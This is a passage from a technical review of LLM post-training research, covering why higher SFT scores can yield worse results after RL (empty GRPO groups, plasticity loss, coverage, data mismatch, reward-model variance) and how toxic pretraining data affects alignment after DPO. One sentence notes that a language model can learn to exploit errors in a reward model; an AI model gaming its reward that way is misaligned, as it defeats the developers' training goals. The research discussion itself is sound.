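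The early and final scores are average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, with 64 attempts at each question. For every SFT recipe, Kang and colleagues ran RL at least four times, tested at least four checkpoints along the way and reported the best result. A team that runs RL only once should expect a somewhat lower score. This shouldn't change the ranking of the recipes much, since every recipe's score was the best of several results.

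One group of experiments used examples from a single source and varied only the amount of training. The Mistral model's accuracy after SFT rose for up to four passes through the data, but its accuracy after RL stopped improving after two. Eight passes took four times the compute of two and gave a better score after SFT, but a visibly worse one after RL. In a comparison using Llama 3 and the MATH-500 benchmark, a model trained on more varied examples without repeating them was 5 points behind after SFT but 5.9 points ahead after RL.

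Never repeating data would also have been a mistake, because in most experiments two passes over half the examples worked better than one pass over all of them, both before and after RL.

In the other group, the amount of training stayed the same and the choice of examples varied. Short solutions raised SFT accuracy fastest, because they were closer to what the model already wrote, but they led to worse results after RL than a random selection did. This matters because many methods for selecting SFT data favour examples that are easy or natural for the model.

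With the Qwen3 model, every choice of examples substantially improved the SFT score. After RL, however, most of these models performed worse than one that had skipped SFT. The exceptions had trained on the longest solutions, or on a mix of the 10,000 longest and 10,000 shortest. The mix gave the best final result for Qwen3 in the study, even though short solutions alone were harmful.

### Two better predictors

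Kang and colleagues tested validation loss, for which lower is better, and pass@64 as alternatives to accuracy. The table shows the rank correlation between each score's predictions and the final results.

| What varied | Model | SFT models | Accuracy (pass@1) | Validation loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of training | Llama 3, 8B | 16 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Amount of training | Mistral, 12B | 10 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
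| Choice of examples | Llama 3, 8B | 17 | 0.69 | not usable | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral, 12B | 12 | 0.70 | not usable | 0.98 |

Accuracy after SFT still had a clear positive correlation with the final result in all four comparisons. If we treat 0.75 as an ordinary correlation, picking the most accurate checkpoint would give about 75% of the gain from a perfect forecast, compared with 95% for picking by pass@64. Both methods are far better than choosing at random, and accuracy is good enough to reject the weakest checkpoints.

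Accuracy is less useful for choosing among the best checkpoints. If a team keeps the top quarter by accuracy, restriction of range lowers the correlation between accuracy and the final result from 0.75 across all checkpoints to about 0.49 within that group. For pass@64, the same calculation lowers the correlation only from 0.95 to about 0.83. The 0.49 may still be too high, because the calculation assumes a straight-line relationship. In the experiments with repeated data, the final result levelled off or fell while SFT accuracy was still rising.

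Accuracy did worse than pass@64, with a lower correlation between stages. Noise in the early test is unlikely to explain the difference, since averaging over 64 attempts removes most of that noise. More attempts per question would therefore not have helped much.

Each correlation is based on few models. With 16 models, the 95% interval for 0.75 runs from about 0.40 to 0.91, and the interval for 0.95 from about 0.86 to 0.98. With 10 models, the intervals are wider and overlap more. But both scores come from the same models, and pass@64 had the higher correlation in all four comparisons, which is better evidence than any single correlation.

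Predicting a model's final score is harder than predicting how models will rank. Kang and colleagues fitted a line to half of the SFT models and used it to predict the final scores of the rest, repeating this for 100 random splits. When the amount of training varied, accuracy explained on average 57% of the variance for Llama 3 and 29% for Mistral. Of the two newer predictors, validation loss explained 88% and 79%, and pass@64 explained 87% and 57%. The Mistral figures varied greatly between splits, so it is unclear from them whether validation loss or pass@64 is the better predictor.

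Each predictor has a practical drawback. Pass@64 needs at least 64 answers to every question, and Kang and colleagues sampled 256, which takes a lot of compute when a model writes long solutions. Validation loss takes much less, because the model only has to read the reference solutions. But when candidates have trained on different datasets, the loss also reflects how closely each dataset resembles the validation examples, so Kang and colleagues did not use it to choose between datasets. Perplexity, a form of the same measure, may have failed for Zeng and colleagues for a similar reason, since some variants had trained on the tested objective and others had not.

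### Why the more accurate checkpoint can have a higher loss

Accuracy and validation loss both rose as Kang and colleagues trained for more passes. A rising loss normally means that a model is getting worse, but it can accompany rising accuracy because accuracy measures only how often the model is right, while loss also depends on how confident it is when it is wrong.

As an example, two checkpoints, A and B, answer ten problems, each with a one-token answer. The loss on a problem is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the checkpoint gives to the correct answer. A is unsure about every problem, while B is nearly certain of all its answers, two of which are wrong.

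| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.6 on seven problems, 0.4 on three | 0.99 on eight problems, 0.01 on two |
| Pass@1 | 54% | 79% |
| Average loss | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Pass@8 | 99% | 82% |

B is the better model to release today, but choosing by loss would reject it. Almost all of its loss comes from the two problems on which it is confidently wrong, which also lower its pass@8. A is probably the better starting point for RL, because it gets some correct answers to every problem.

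This explains how validation loss can be a poor guide to a model's current accuracy and still predict its results after RL. It may also explain why validation loss did so poorly in Chang and colleagues' experiment, which measured only accuracy before RL. Qi and colleagues similarly note that post-trained models' confidence does not match how often they are right, so a lower loss doesn't guarantee better answers.

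The example shows only that the two scores can disagree. Overconfidence is one cause of high loss, but a model that has barely started SFT also has a high loss, because it hasn't learned to write solutions in the style of the references.

### Training SFT to saturation

In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) recommend continuing SFT until validation loss stops falling, and only then switching to RL. This seems at first to conflict with Kang and colleagues' warnings.

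In one study, researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 889,000 solutions to mathematics problems and started RL from 12 checkpoints saved during fine-tuning. For each checkpoint, they fitted an S-shaped curve to accuracy as the amount of RL increased. The curve's upper limit, which they called the ceiling, is the accuracy the model would approach with unlimited RL. Starting RL after 720 steps of fine-tuning, less than half a pass through the data, gave a ceiling of 81.1. Starting after 10,800 steps, or about six passes, gave the highest ceiling, 85.7.

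The full set of results supports the advice less strongly than those two figures do. The earliest checkpoint, at 360 steps, had a ceiling of 84.8, and the ceilings from 3,600 steps onwards stayed between 84.6 and 85.7. These are extrapolations from curves that missed later measurements by about half a point on average, so differences of a point or less mean little. The evidence for running SFT for at least a couple of passes is stronger than the evidence for any particular stopping point after that.

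In these results, the correlation between SFT accuracy and the ceiling is 0.68 across all 12 checkpoints and 0.96 without the earliest one. Ding and colleagues also used four smaller datasets, and the next table shows what a team would have lost in each case by choosing the checkpoint with the highest SFT accuracy.

| SFT data | Checkpoints | Ceiling of the most accurate | Highest ceiling | Loss |
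|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples | 5 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 0 |
| 102,000 easy examples | 5 | 77.5 | 78.1 | 0.6 |
| 102,000 mixed examples | 5 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 0 |
| 102,000 hard examples | 5 | 80.6 | 85.2 | 4.6 |
| 889,000 examples | 12 | 85.1 | 85.7 | 0.6 |

In four of the five cases, the usual practice would have lost almost no points. In the fifth it would have lost 4.6, but that loss may not be real. It depends on a curve that predicts a gain of 9.8 points from RL for one checkpoint trained on the hard examples, while the predicted gains for the other four checkpoints trained on those examples are 3.5 to 5.1.

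Ding and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.90 between the lowest validation loss reached on each dataset and the highest ceiling. Unlike Kang and colleagues, they could compare datasets this way because they measured every model's loss on the same 199 problems. But they calculated the correlation from five datasets, so its 95% interval is wide, from about −0.99 to −0.09.

The correlation was even stronger, at −0.98, in a repeat of the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that used the best accuracy actually reached instead of a fitted ceiling. Ordinary SFT accuracy predicted the result at least as well, with a correlation above 0.99. RL had added only 1 to 3 points to each model, while their SFT scores ranged from 24 to 67, so any score that tracked SFT accuracy would have predicted the final result.

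### Where the two studies agree

Kang et al. and Ding et al. both found that severe overfitting during SFT harms the results of RL. Ding et al. define severe overfitting as a validation loss at least 10% above its minimum. When they kept training on the 102,000 easy examples for about 30 passes, the ceiling on performance after RL fell sharply. Qi et al. saw a milder form of this pattern. With 100,000 examples, accuracy on mathematics levelled off after about eight passes, and accuracy on other kinds of reasoning peaked after two to four. RL improved models less the further SFT continued past those points.

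The number of passes through the training data doesn't determine when the harm begins. Eight passes were too many for Kang and colleagues' Mistral model, but Ding and colleagues' model had a ceiling of 85.1, close to its best, after about eight passes through 889,000 examples. Models take longer to overfit a large and varied dataset, so validation loss is a safer guide than a fixed number of passes.

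The two groups' results differ more on whether SFT is worth doing at all. Without SFT, the Qwen2.5 model's ceiling was 71.3, lower than with any of the SFT checkpoints. Kang and colleagues' Qwen3 model usually did better when RL started directly from the base model. The two groups used different base models, data and RL settings, so we can't tell from these experiments which difference was responsible.

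A checkpoint with higher accuracy but slightly higher loss is harder to judge. Ding and colleagues found that small or easy datasets often gave their highest ceilings at such checkpoints, when the loss was 2% to 10% above its minimum. Kang and colleagues would not reject such a checkpoint either, because they discard one only when another has both higher accuracy and lower loss. They rank the remaining checkpoints by pass@64.

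## Why a higher fine-tuning score can lead to a worse result after reinforcement learning

A checkpoint's gain from RL depends on its accuracy after SFT, how its correct answers are spread across questions, and how easily further training can change it. The earlier comparisons by Kang and colleagues and by Ding and colleagues show that heavy SFT can harm the final result, and several research groups have since tried to explain why.

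### What GRPO learns from a group of answers

Most of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an RL method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. As in the Olmo 3 team's RL stage, the model writes a group of g answers to each question and learns from how each answer's reward compares with the group's average. Here a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. PPO, an older method, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, while GRPO uses the group's average instead. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage (its reward minus the average) of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.

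Aphale and Liu calculate how much the rewards in a group can be expected to vary. Let p be the chance that the model gets the question right, and r̄ the share of right answers in the group. Since every reward is 0 or 1, the variance of the group's rewards is r̄(1 − r̄). The number of right answers follows a binomial distribution, so r̄ has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/g, and the mean of r̄² is p² + p(1 − p)/g. Therefore

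expected variance = p − p² − p(1 − p)/g = p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g

With eight answers, the variance is 0.219 at p = 0.5, 0.133 at p = 0.187 and 0.017 at p = 0.02. Aphale and Liu also prove that the average squared size of the update is at most a constant times this variance.

Many versions of GRPO divide each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which boosts groups with only one or two right answers. Even then, *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) shows, the largest possible update shrinks as the split between right and wrong becomes more uneven. And no rescaling helps if all the answers are right or all are wrong, because every advantage is then zero. The chance of such an empty group is

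(1 − p)^g + p^g

The next table gives the success rate below which most groups are empty, and the share of empty groups at two success rates from Aphale and Liu's experiment.

| Answers per question (g) | Most groups are empty below | Empty groups at p = 0.187 | Empty groups at p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.159 | 44% | 92% |
| 8 | 0.083 | 19% | 85% |
| 16 | 0.042 | 4% | 72% |
| 32 | 0.021 | 0.1% | 52% |

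Larger groups help little when a model is almost always wrong. If p, the chance of a right answer, is 0.02, going from 8 answers to 16 raises the share of useful groups (those with both right and wrong answers) from 15% to 28%. But it also doubles the number of answers generated, so the number of useful groups per answer hardly changes. A team can also discard empty groups and try other questions, but *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that generating the discarded answers has already used compute. Collecting 100 useful groups of eight takes about 124 groups at p = 0.187 and 670 at p = 0.02. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) notes that if p is zero, no way of choosing questions can create a signal. Questions that are too easy also produce empty groups. At p = 0.95, every answer is right in about two-thirds of groups of eight.

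The formula applies to one question at a time, so average accuracy alone doesn't determine the share of empty groups. Suppose a checkpoint solves half the questions in 37.4% of attempts and never solves the other half. Its average is still 18.7%, but 51% of its groups are empty, compared with 19% if every question had the same success rate. For a given average, differences between questions can only increase the share of empty groups. Extra SFT could therefore raise accuracy and weaken RL, even when the questions aren't too easy overall, if it made the checkpoint almost always succeed on some questions it used to solve occasionally and almost always fail on others.

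### Aphale and Liu's coding models

Aphale and Liu fine-tuned two coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, on 5,000 programming problems with worked solutions from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They saved checkpoints after 1.0 to 5.8 passes through the data, then trained each one for 400 steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO, using eight sampled answers per problem. An answer earned a reward only if it passed all the tests. For this stage, they selected about 1,100 new problems that a checkpoint from the middle of the range had solved in 1 to 14 of 16 attempts. They repeated the whole experiment with three random seeds.

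The reported pass@10 is the peak from evaluations run every 50 steps during RL, on 40 test problems with 20 answers each. A larger evaluation, run before and after RL, used 128 answers per problem. The table shows averages over the three seeds.

| Model and SFT passes | Entropy before RL | Pass@1 before RL | Peak pass@10 during RL | Pass@10 before RL, larger evaluation | Pass@10 after RL, larger evaluation |
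|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 | 0.663 | 0.597 |
| Qwen, 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 | 0.660 | 0.643 |
| Qwen, 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 | 0.655 | 0.594 |
| Qwen, 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 | 0.675 | 0.566 |
| Qwen, 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 | 0.700 | 0.553 |
| DeepSeek, 1.0 | 0.399 | 0.351 | 0.861 | 0.838 | 0.841 |
| DeepSeek, 1.9 | 0.274 | 0.383 | 0.891 | 0.860 | 0.884 |
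| DeepSeek, 3.8 | 0.285 | 0.413 | 0.881 | 0.852 | 0.870 |
| DeepSeek, 5.8 | 0.185 | 0.413 | 0.888 | 0.854 | 0.875 |

For Qwen, more SFT raised pass@1 from 0.151 to 0.187, but the peak during RL fell from 0.806 to 0.481. The checkpoint that was most accurate after SFT had the lowest RL peak with every seed. DeepSeek showed no such reversal. All four of its checkpoints improved slightly with RL and finished close together, so the choice of checkpoint hardly mattered.

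The headline comparison compares pass@1 before RL with pass@10 during it. The larger evaluation measures pass@10 at both stages, and higher scores before RL still go with lower scores during it, with a rank correlation of −0.70 across the five Qwen averages. But the gap between the checkpoints after 1.0 and 5.8 passes shrinks from 32.5 points to 4.4, and the best result now comes from 1.9 passes. Taking more answers per problem makes an estimate of pass@10 more precise but doesn't systematically raise or lower it, so sample size alone can't explain such a large change. How much performance is lost by choosing the most accurate checkpoint is therefore quite uncertain, even for this one model.

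RL also lowered pass@10 for every Qwen checkpoint on the larger evaluation, by 1.7 to 14.8 points. The highest Qwen pass@10 there, 0.700, came from the most heavily fine-tuned checkpoint, measured before RL, so a developer who cared only about pass@10 would have done best to skip RL. The experiment shows which checkpoints lost the least under this RL recipe, but these may not be the ones that would gain the most under a better recipe.

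Some loss of pass@10 may be a normal effect of RL. Pass@1 did rise for the checkpoint after one pass. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) finds that RL can leave a model able to solve fewer problems, because it mostly reinforces success on problems the model could already solve. However, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that RL improved pass@k even at large k.

### What the empty groups explain

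Aphale and Liu attribute the Qwen reversal to a cycle. Long SFT lowers entropy, so the eight answers to a question become nearly identical and earn the same reward. RL then has almost no signal, and the model can't recover. In the seed they describe in detail, the checkpoint trained for 5.8 passes had fallen to a pass@1 of 0.020 by step 200. At that pass@1, the formula gives 85% empty groups.

Before RL, however, the formula ranks the two checkpoints in the wrong order. At the measured averages, it predicts that 27% of groups would be empty for the checkpoint after one pass and 19% for the one after 5.8 passes. Differences between problems make the true shares larger but don't reverse the order. The share of groups with no right answer is exactly 1 − pass@g, and the pass@10 figures imply at least 34% for the first checkpoint and 30% for the second on the test problems. In Aphale and Liu's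 workshop abstract, the threshold of 0.083 correctly classifies both models before any RL. But every Qwen checkpoint started at 1.8 to 2.3 times the threshold, so a team applying it then would have expected no collapse.

Empty groups also cannot have started the fall, because a group with no signal leaves the model unchanged, so something else lowered accuracy first. By step 50, pass@1 had already dropped from 0.187 to 0.085, a pass rate at which about half the groups still carried a signal. Empty groups may explain why recovery was then so slow, though pass@10 did rise from 0.176 at step 200 to 0.331 at step 400.

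In the tool-use experiment by Cheng and colleagues, RL collapsed when it started from the most accurate checkpoint. One possible trigger is that RL systems often use one program to generate answers and another to compute updates, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. This discrepancy was about five times as large after 16 passes of SFT as after 8, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to partial overfitting to the teacher model that wrote the examples. They attribute the extremely unlikely tokens that make RL harder to a separate cause, which is that the context includes text returned by the tools and not written by the model. They could also stabilise training by using each batch of answers for one update instead of four, so the RL settings were partly responsible for the collapse.

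### The entropy screen, the step-150 check and the failed remedies

Aphale and Liu propose two checks. The first, which needs no RL, flags a checkpoint if its entropy is below 0.18. They measure entropy only at the first token of the answer, so the check takes one quick pass over each prompt but doesn't directly measure variety later in the answer. Across the 15 Qwen runs, this entropy had a rank correlation of +0.69 with peak pass@10, compared with −0.75 for pass@1.

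The second check comes at step 150 of RL. It stops a run if entropy has dropped by more than half since step 10, which saves 62.5% of the run's compute. With the seed they used to set the cut-offs, the two checks gave these results:

| SFT passes | Entropy before RL | Entropy lost by step 150 | Flagged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.249 | 24% | neither |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 44% | first check |
| 2.9 | 0.137 | 56% | both |
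| 3.8 | 0.192 | 28% | neither |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 64% | both |

Both checks flag the worst checkpoint. But both accept the one after 3.8 passes, which finished second worst, and the first flags the one after 1.9 passes, which finished best on the larger evaluation. In their slides, Aphale and Liu credit the checks with a gain of 9 points, from 0.553 to 0.643, for picking the 1.9-pass checkpoint. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest entropy would have gained 4.4 points. The first check correctly accepted all the DeepSeek checkpoints, but the last one's entropy, 0.185, was barely above a cut-off fitted to the other model.

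They also tried two remedies, with one seed each. The first was a KL penalty, which discourages RL from moving the model's output probabilities far from where they started. It lowered peak pass@10 from 0.824 to 0.684 for the checkpoint trained for one pass, and from 0.527 to 0.461 for the one trained for 5.8 passes. They tried only one penalty strength, so a different one might have worked.

The other remedy was label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct token to all the others during SFT. It raised entropy and produced the highest pass@1 in the study, 0.600, but peak pass@10 during RL was then only 0.214, the lowest in the study. Aphale and Liu conclude that entropy is necessary but not sufficient, since smoothing spreads probability over useless tokens as well as useful ones. The empty-group explanation is unlikely to account for this failure unless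 success rates varied enormously between problems, because a question that a model solves in 60% of attempts produces an empty group, one without mixed rewards, less than 2% of the time.

### Loss of plasticity

Another possibility is that the signal is there but the model no longer responds well to it. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) defines loss of plasticity as a decline in how much a model can improve on new data with a fixed amount of training. This differs from forgetting, in which a model loses what it had already learned.

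Researchers trained small language models on eight languages in turn, repeated the cycle up to 48 times, and after each cycle measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. All the models eventually learned it more slowly. The slowdown began in the first cycles for the model with 5 million parameters, but only after the seventh for the one with 83 million. The largest, with 314 million, at first learned Vietnamese faster because of its training on the other languages. Larger models therefore seem to keep their ability to learn for longer, and these experiments alone wouldn't imply a problem after a few passes of SFT on a model with billions of parameters.

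Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *When RL Fails after SFT*. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics for either 2 or 32 passes and then ran GRPO. The scores below are average accuracy on eight benchmarks, five in mathematics and three in other subjects.

| Starting checkpoint | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 |
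| 32 passes, then repaired | 5.4 | 17.5 |

The checkpoint after 32 passes was slightly more accurate before RL, but its entropy was 0.024 compared with 0.184. Its gradients during RL were much larger, yet its weights moved less and it improved less. A shortage of mixed groups should make gradients smaller, so this looks like a different problem. Liu and colleagues suggest that extreme SFT leaves the weights in a region where RL steps rarely improve the model.

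The repair averages the overtrained weights with those of the base model, then resets the neurons most responsible for overconfident predictions to their base values. Averaging alone raised the final score from 14.9 to 17.0, which shows that an overtrained checkpoint can be repaired between SFT and RL. The fully repaired model had the lowest score before RL and the highest after it. Its half-point lead over the checkpoint after 2 passes means little, because other settings of the repair gave 15.6 to 17.3, and the reported one was the best of those tried on the same benchmarks. Thirty-two passes is also far more than most teams would use. In a second experiment, on tool use with an 8-billion-parameter model, overtraining lowered the score after RL by only 1.3 points.

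### Examples the model would not have written

SFT examples usually come from another model or from people, whereas RL trains a model on its own answers. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* that this mismatch is why a model with a higher SFT score can end up worse after RL. Suppose the examples often open a solution with step A and continue with B and C. The model learns to write A, but it would rarely continue with B and C by itself. During RL, it then starts with A but can't reliably complete the solution.

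Their method, PEAR, gives each token in the SFT data a weight that depends on what follows it:

weight of token t ≈ product, over all later tokens, of (student's probability / source's probability)

If the source gives B and C a joint probability of 0.72 and the student gives them 0.02, the weight on A would be 0.02/0.72, or about 0.03. Multiplying hundreds of such ratios would be unstable, so Zhang and colleagues keep each one between 0.92 and 1.35. An implausible continuation then reduces the weight only gradually, over many tokens.

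The first comparison covered 19 models fine-tuned with different objectives on logic puzzles, and their ranking changed considerably after identical RL. For the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the best SFT score came from an objective that trained only on tokens to which the model already assigned high probability. After RL, the model trained this way ranked last. Pass@k at large k didn't always match the ranking after RL either. Training used a single pass over the data by default, so repeated data is unlikely to be the cause. The Qwen3 reversal would also fit the entropy account, because training only on likely tokens concentrates more probability on them.

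PEAR itself improved results after RL in most comparisons. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | Ordinary SFT, then GRPO | PEAR, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | 28% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 14% | 39% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 39% | 43% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 35% | 41% |

Zhang and colleagues note that the gain was largest for the DeepSeek-distilled model, whose outputs differed most from the examples, which came from a Qwen3 model. We would expect this if a mismatch were the cause, but it is only one model, and the other three gained between 4 and 6 points. Their variant that weights each token by its own ratio, leaving out later tokens, is a better test. It did worse than ordinary SFT for three of four Qwen3 models, by 6 points for the largest, so the later tokens do seem to matter.

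One of Kang and colleagues' findings is hard to reconcile with this account. Fine-tuning on short solutions that resembled what the model already wrote should have reduced the mismatch, but it led to worse results after RL than fine-tuning on a random selection. Closeness to the model's own outputs therefore can't be the only thing that makes SFT data good for RL.

### Coverage

*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) starts with the empty groups in which every answer is wrong. RL can reinforce a correct answer only if the model writes one, so it matters how many questions the model can answer correctly at least once within the sampling budget. The paper calls this coverage. Formally, coverage depends on the share of good answers to which the model gives at most 1/N of the probability that the data source gives them. A smaller share means better coverage, and finding the good answers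 outside that share takes a number of samples roughly proportional to N. Nobody can measure the share directly, so the paper uses pass@16 instead.

Ordinary SFT keeps raising the probability of examples the model can already reproduce, which can lower the probability of other correct answers. In each batch, TailSFT skips the examples whose loss has fallen most since SFT began. In tests with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model, it raised pass@16 in 15 of 18 combinations of training data and benchmark, while pass@1 rose in nine and fell in nine.

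They then ran GRPO from some of these checkpoints. On a set of short Python problems called MBPP+, the results were as follows:

| SFT data and method | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@16 before RL | Pass@1 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCode, ordinary | 53.0% | 74.7% | 69.6% |
| BigCode, TailSFT | 51.4% | 78.8% | 73.5% |
| Magicoder, ordinary | 55.4% | 75.3% | 70.5% |
| Magicoder, TailSFT | 54.6% | 78.7% | 73.2% |
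| OpenCodeInstruct, ordinary | 58.3% | 81.2% | 74.7% |
| OpenCodeInstruct, TailSFT | 55.8% | 82.4% | 76.3% |

Each TailSFT checkpoint started behind its counterpart on pass@1 and finished ahead, by 1.6 to 3.9 points. Unlike the headline Qwen result, this reversal is measured the same way before and after RL. Across all six checkpoints, pass@16 before RL matches the final ranking exactly, while pass@1 before RL has a rank correlation of only 0.54 with it. Choosing on pass@1 would still have selected the second-best checkpoint, just 1.6 points below the best. In the two mathematics comparisons, TailSFT started slightly ahead and stayed ahead.

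Liu and colleagues' results also fit this account. On one mathematics benchmark, their checkpoint after 32 passes had a higher pass@1 than the one after 2 passes but a lower pass@k (about 27% compared with 30.5%). The Qwen coding models fit it much less well. Their pass@10 before RL, which is close to what a group of eight samples can reach, rose with more SFT while the final results fell. Their pass@64 fell, but only from 0.932 to 0.897.

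### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A similar reversal can happen when a team chooses the reward instead of the checkpoint. For open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answer, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. They usually judge it by accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can improve more slowly when trained with a more accurate reward model, because accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are.

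The speed of learning depends on the variance of the reward over the answers that the language model is likely to write. For a right-or-wrong reward, this variance is p(1 − p), the same quantity as in the GRPO formula. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times as long. In a simplified setting, they also prove that learning can be arbitrarily slower with a perfectly accurate reward model than with one that gets almost every pair wrong. Learning is faster with the inaccurate model because it gives a very high score to a single good answer.

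The experiment used a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and an established reward model as a stand-in for people's true preferences. It compared six reward models. Five were trained to varying accuracy, and the sixth was made by compressing the differences between the true scores without changing their order. The sixth had perfect accuracy and the lowest variance, and true reward rose significantly more slowly with it than with less accurate models. After one pass of RL, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of them built to demonstrate the effect, and the 95% interval for the 0.83 correlation runs from about 0.07 to 0.98.

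The advantage of a less accurate reward model may also be temporary. In longer runs, true reward levelled off sooner when the language model was trained with the trained reward models than with the true scores, and it could fall as the language model learned to exploit errors in the reward. The best reward model also differs between language models, because a reward model that gives clearly different scores to one model's likely answers may give nearly equal scores to another's. A reward model's score on a general benchmark is therefore incomplete evidence until a team has measured how much its rewards vary across answers from the checkpoint the team intends to train.

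### When each mechanism predicts a reversal

These mechanisms can operate together, but they predict reversals under different conditions and suggest different remedies.

| Mechanism | A higher-scoring candidate should finish lower if | The reversal should shrink with |
|---|---|---|
| Empty groups | it gets more of the RL questions entirely right or entirely wrong | RL questions of a more suitable difficulty |
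| Poor coverage | its pass@k is lower when k is close to the group size | SFT that stops reinforcing examples the model already fits |
| Loss of plasticity | much longer SFT has moved its weights far from the base model | averaging with the base model before RL |
| Data mismatch | its SFT examples contain long passages it would rarely write, even after a single pass | examples from the model itself, or PEAR's weights |
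| Low reward variance | a more accurate reward model barely separates the answers it is likely to write, and the RL run is short | a reward with wider gaps between good and bad answers |

A team can test the first two conditions before RL by sampling a full group of answers to each RL question, at the temperature RL will use, and counting the mixed groups. If the higher-scoring checkpoint has at least as many mixed groups as its rivals but still gains less from RL, something else is the cause. This seems true of the Qwen coding models, at least on the 40 test problems. All five models had also trained on the same examples, so a mismatch could explain their order only if it grew with each pass. Loss of plasticity or unstable RL is the likelier cause. To tell them apart, a team would need to try a repair like Liu and colleagues' on one set of runs and gentler RL settings on another.

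## Alignment scores before and after post-training

RL on mathematics rewards the same ability that an early mathematics test measures. Alignment is harder to track across stages because post-training often aims to change it. A base model that writes offensive text may be easier to correct than one that writes less of it, so a toxicity score before post-training doesn't predict how either will respond. To find out which early models end up better behaved, researchers have to give several of them the same post-training and test them before and after. Most experiments that do this vary the pretraining or midtraining data and keep the later stages the same.

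### Toxic text in the pretraining data

Developers commonly filter toxic text out of pretraining data. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined how this affects a model after post-training. The researchers trained one-billion-parameter Olmo models on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abusive content. The posts made up 0% to 25% of the total, and the researchers trained two models on each mixture, using different seeds. The models continued 3,000 prompts from Toxigen, which contains harmless and toxic statements about minority groups, and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of unfinished sentences that tend to draw out toxic text. An automatic rater scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100.

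The table compares the model trained only on clean text with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. "Steering" means shifting the model's activations away from toxicity as it generates text.

| Treatment | Toxigen, clean | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
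| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |

A team choosing the less toxic base model would have picked the clean model, which scored 8.1 points better on Toxigen than the 4chan model. After DPO, the clean model scored 11.4 points worse. The 4chan model had improved by 19.5 points more than the clean model, about 2.4 times the 8.1 points needed to close the initial gap.

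The reversal after SFT is much smaller, and a 1.7-point gap with two seeds per model would be weak evidence by itself. However, all four 4chan mixtures in the SFT comparison, from 5% to 20%, scored below the clean model on both sets of prompts. Across the five mixtures, the rank correlation between toxicity before and after post-training is −0.70 on Toxigen for both SFT and DPO. The final scores span less than 2 points after SFT and 12 points after DPO, so selecting the least toxic model before post-training would do little harm with SFT but a lot with DPO.

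The order of the base models had already reversed when the researchers asked them for respectful text. A team that had included this request in its early test would have chosen the better candidate without extra training.

Li and colleagues suggest that a model that has read more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so later training can suppress it without disturbing much else. A model stores concepts as directions in its activation space, and if it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap. A concept's overlap is the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical or opposite ones. With 12 concepts in four dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by 0.43 or more. In a toy model of that size, patterns that rarely appeared in training overlapped heavily with others, and the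 overlap fell when the researchers added examples of them.

They looked for the same effect in the Olmo models using probes. Each probe is a simple classifier trained to separate toxic from harmless text based on the activations of a single attention head, one of 384 small processing units in the model. The average probe was about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate with 25% 4chan text than with none, and more heads reached high accuracy.

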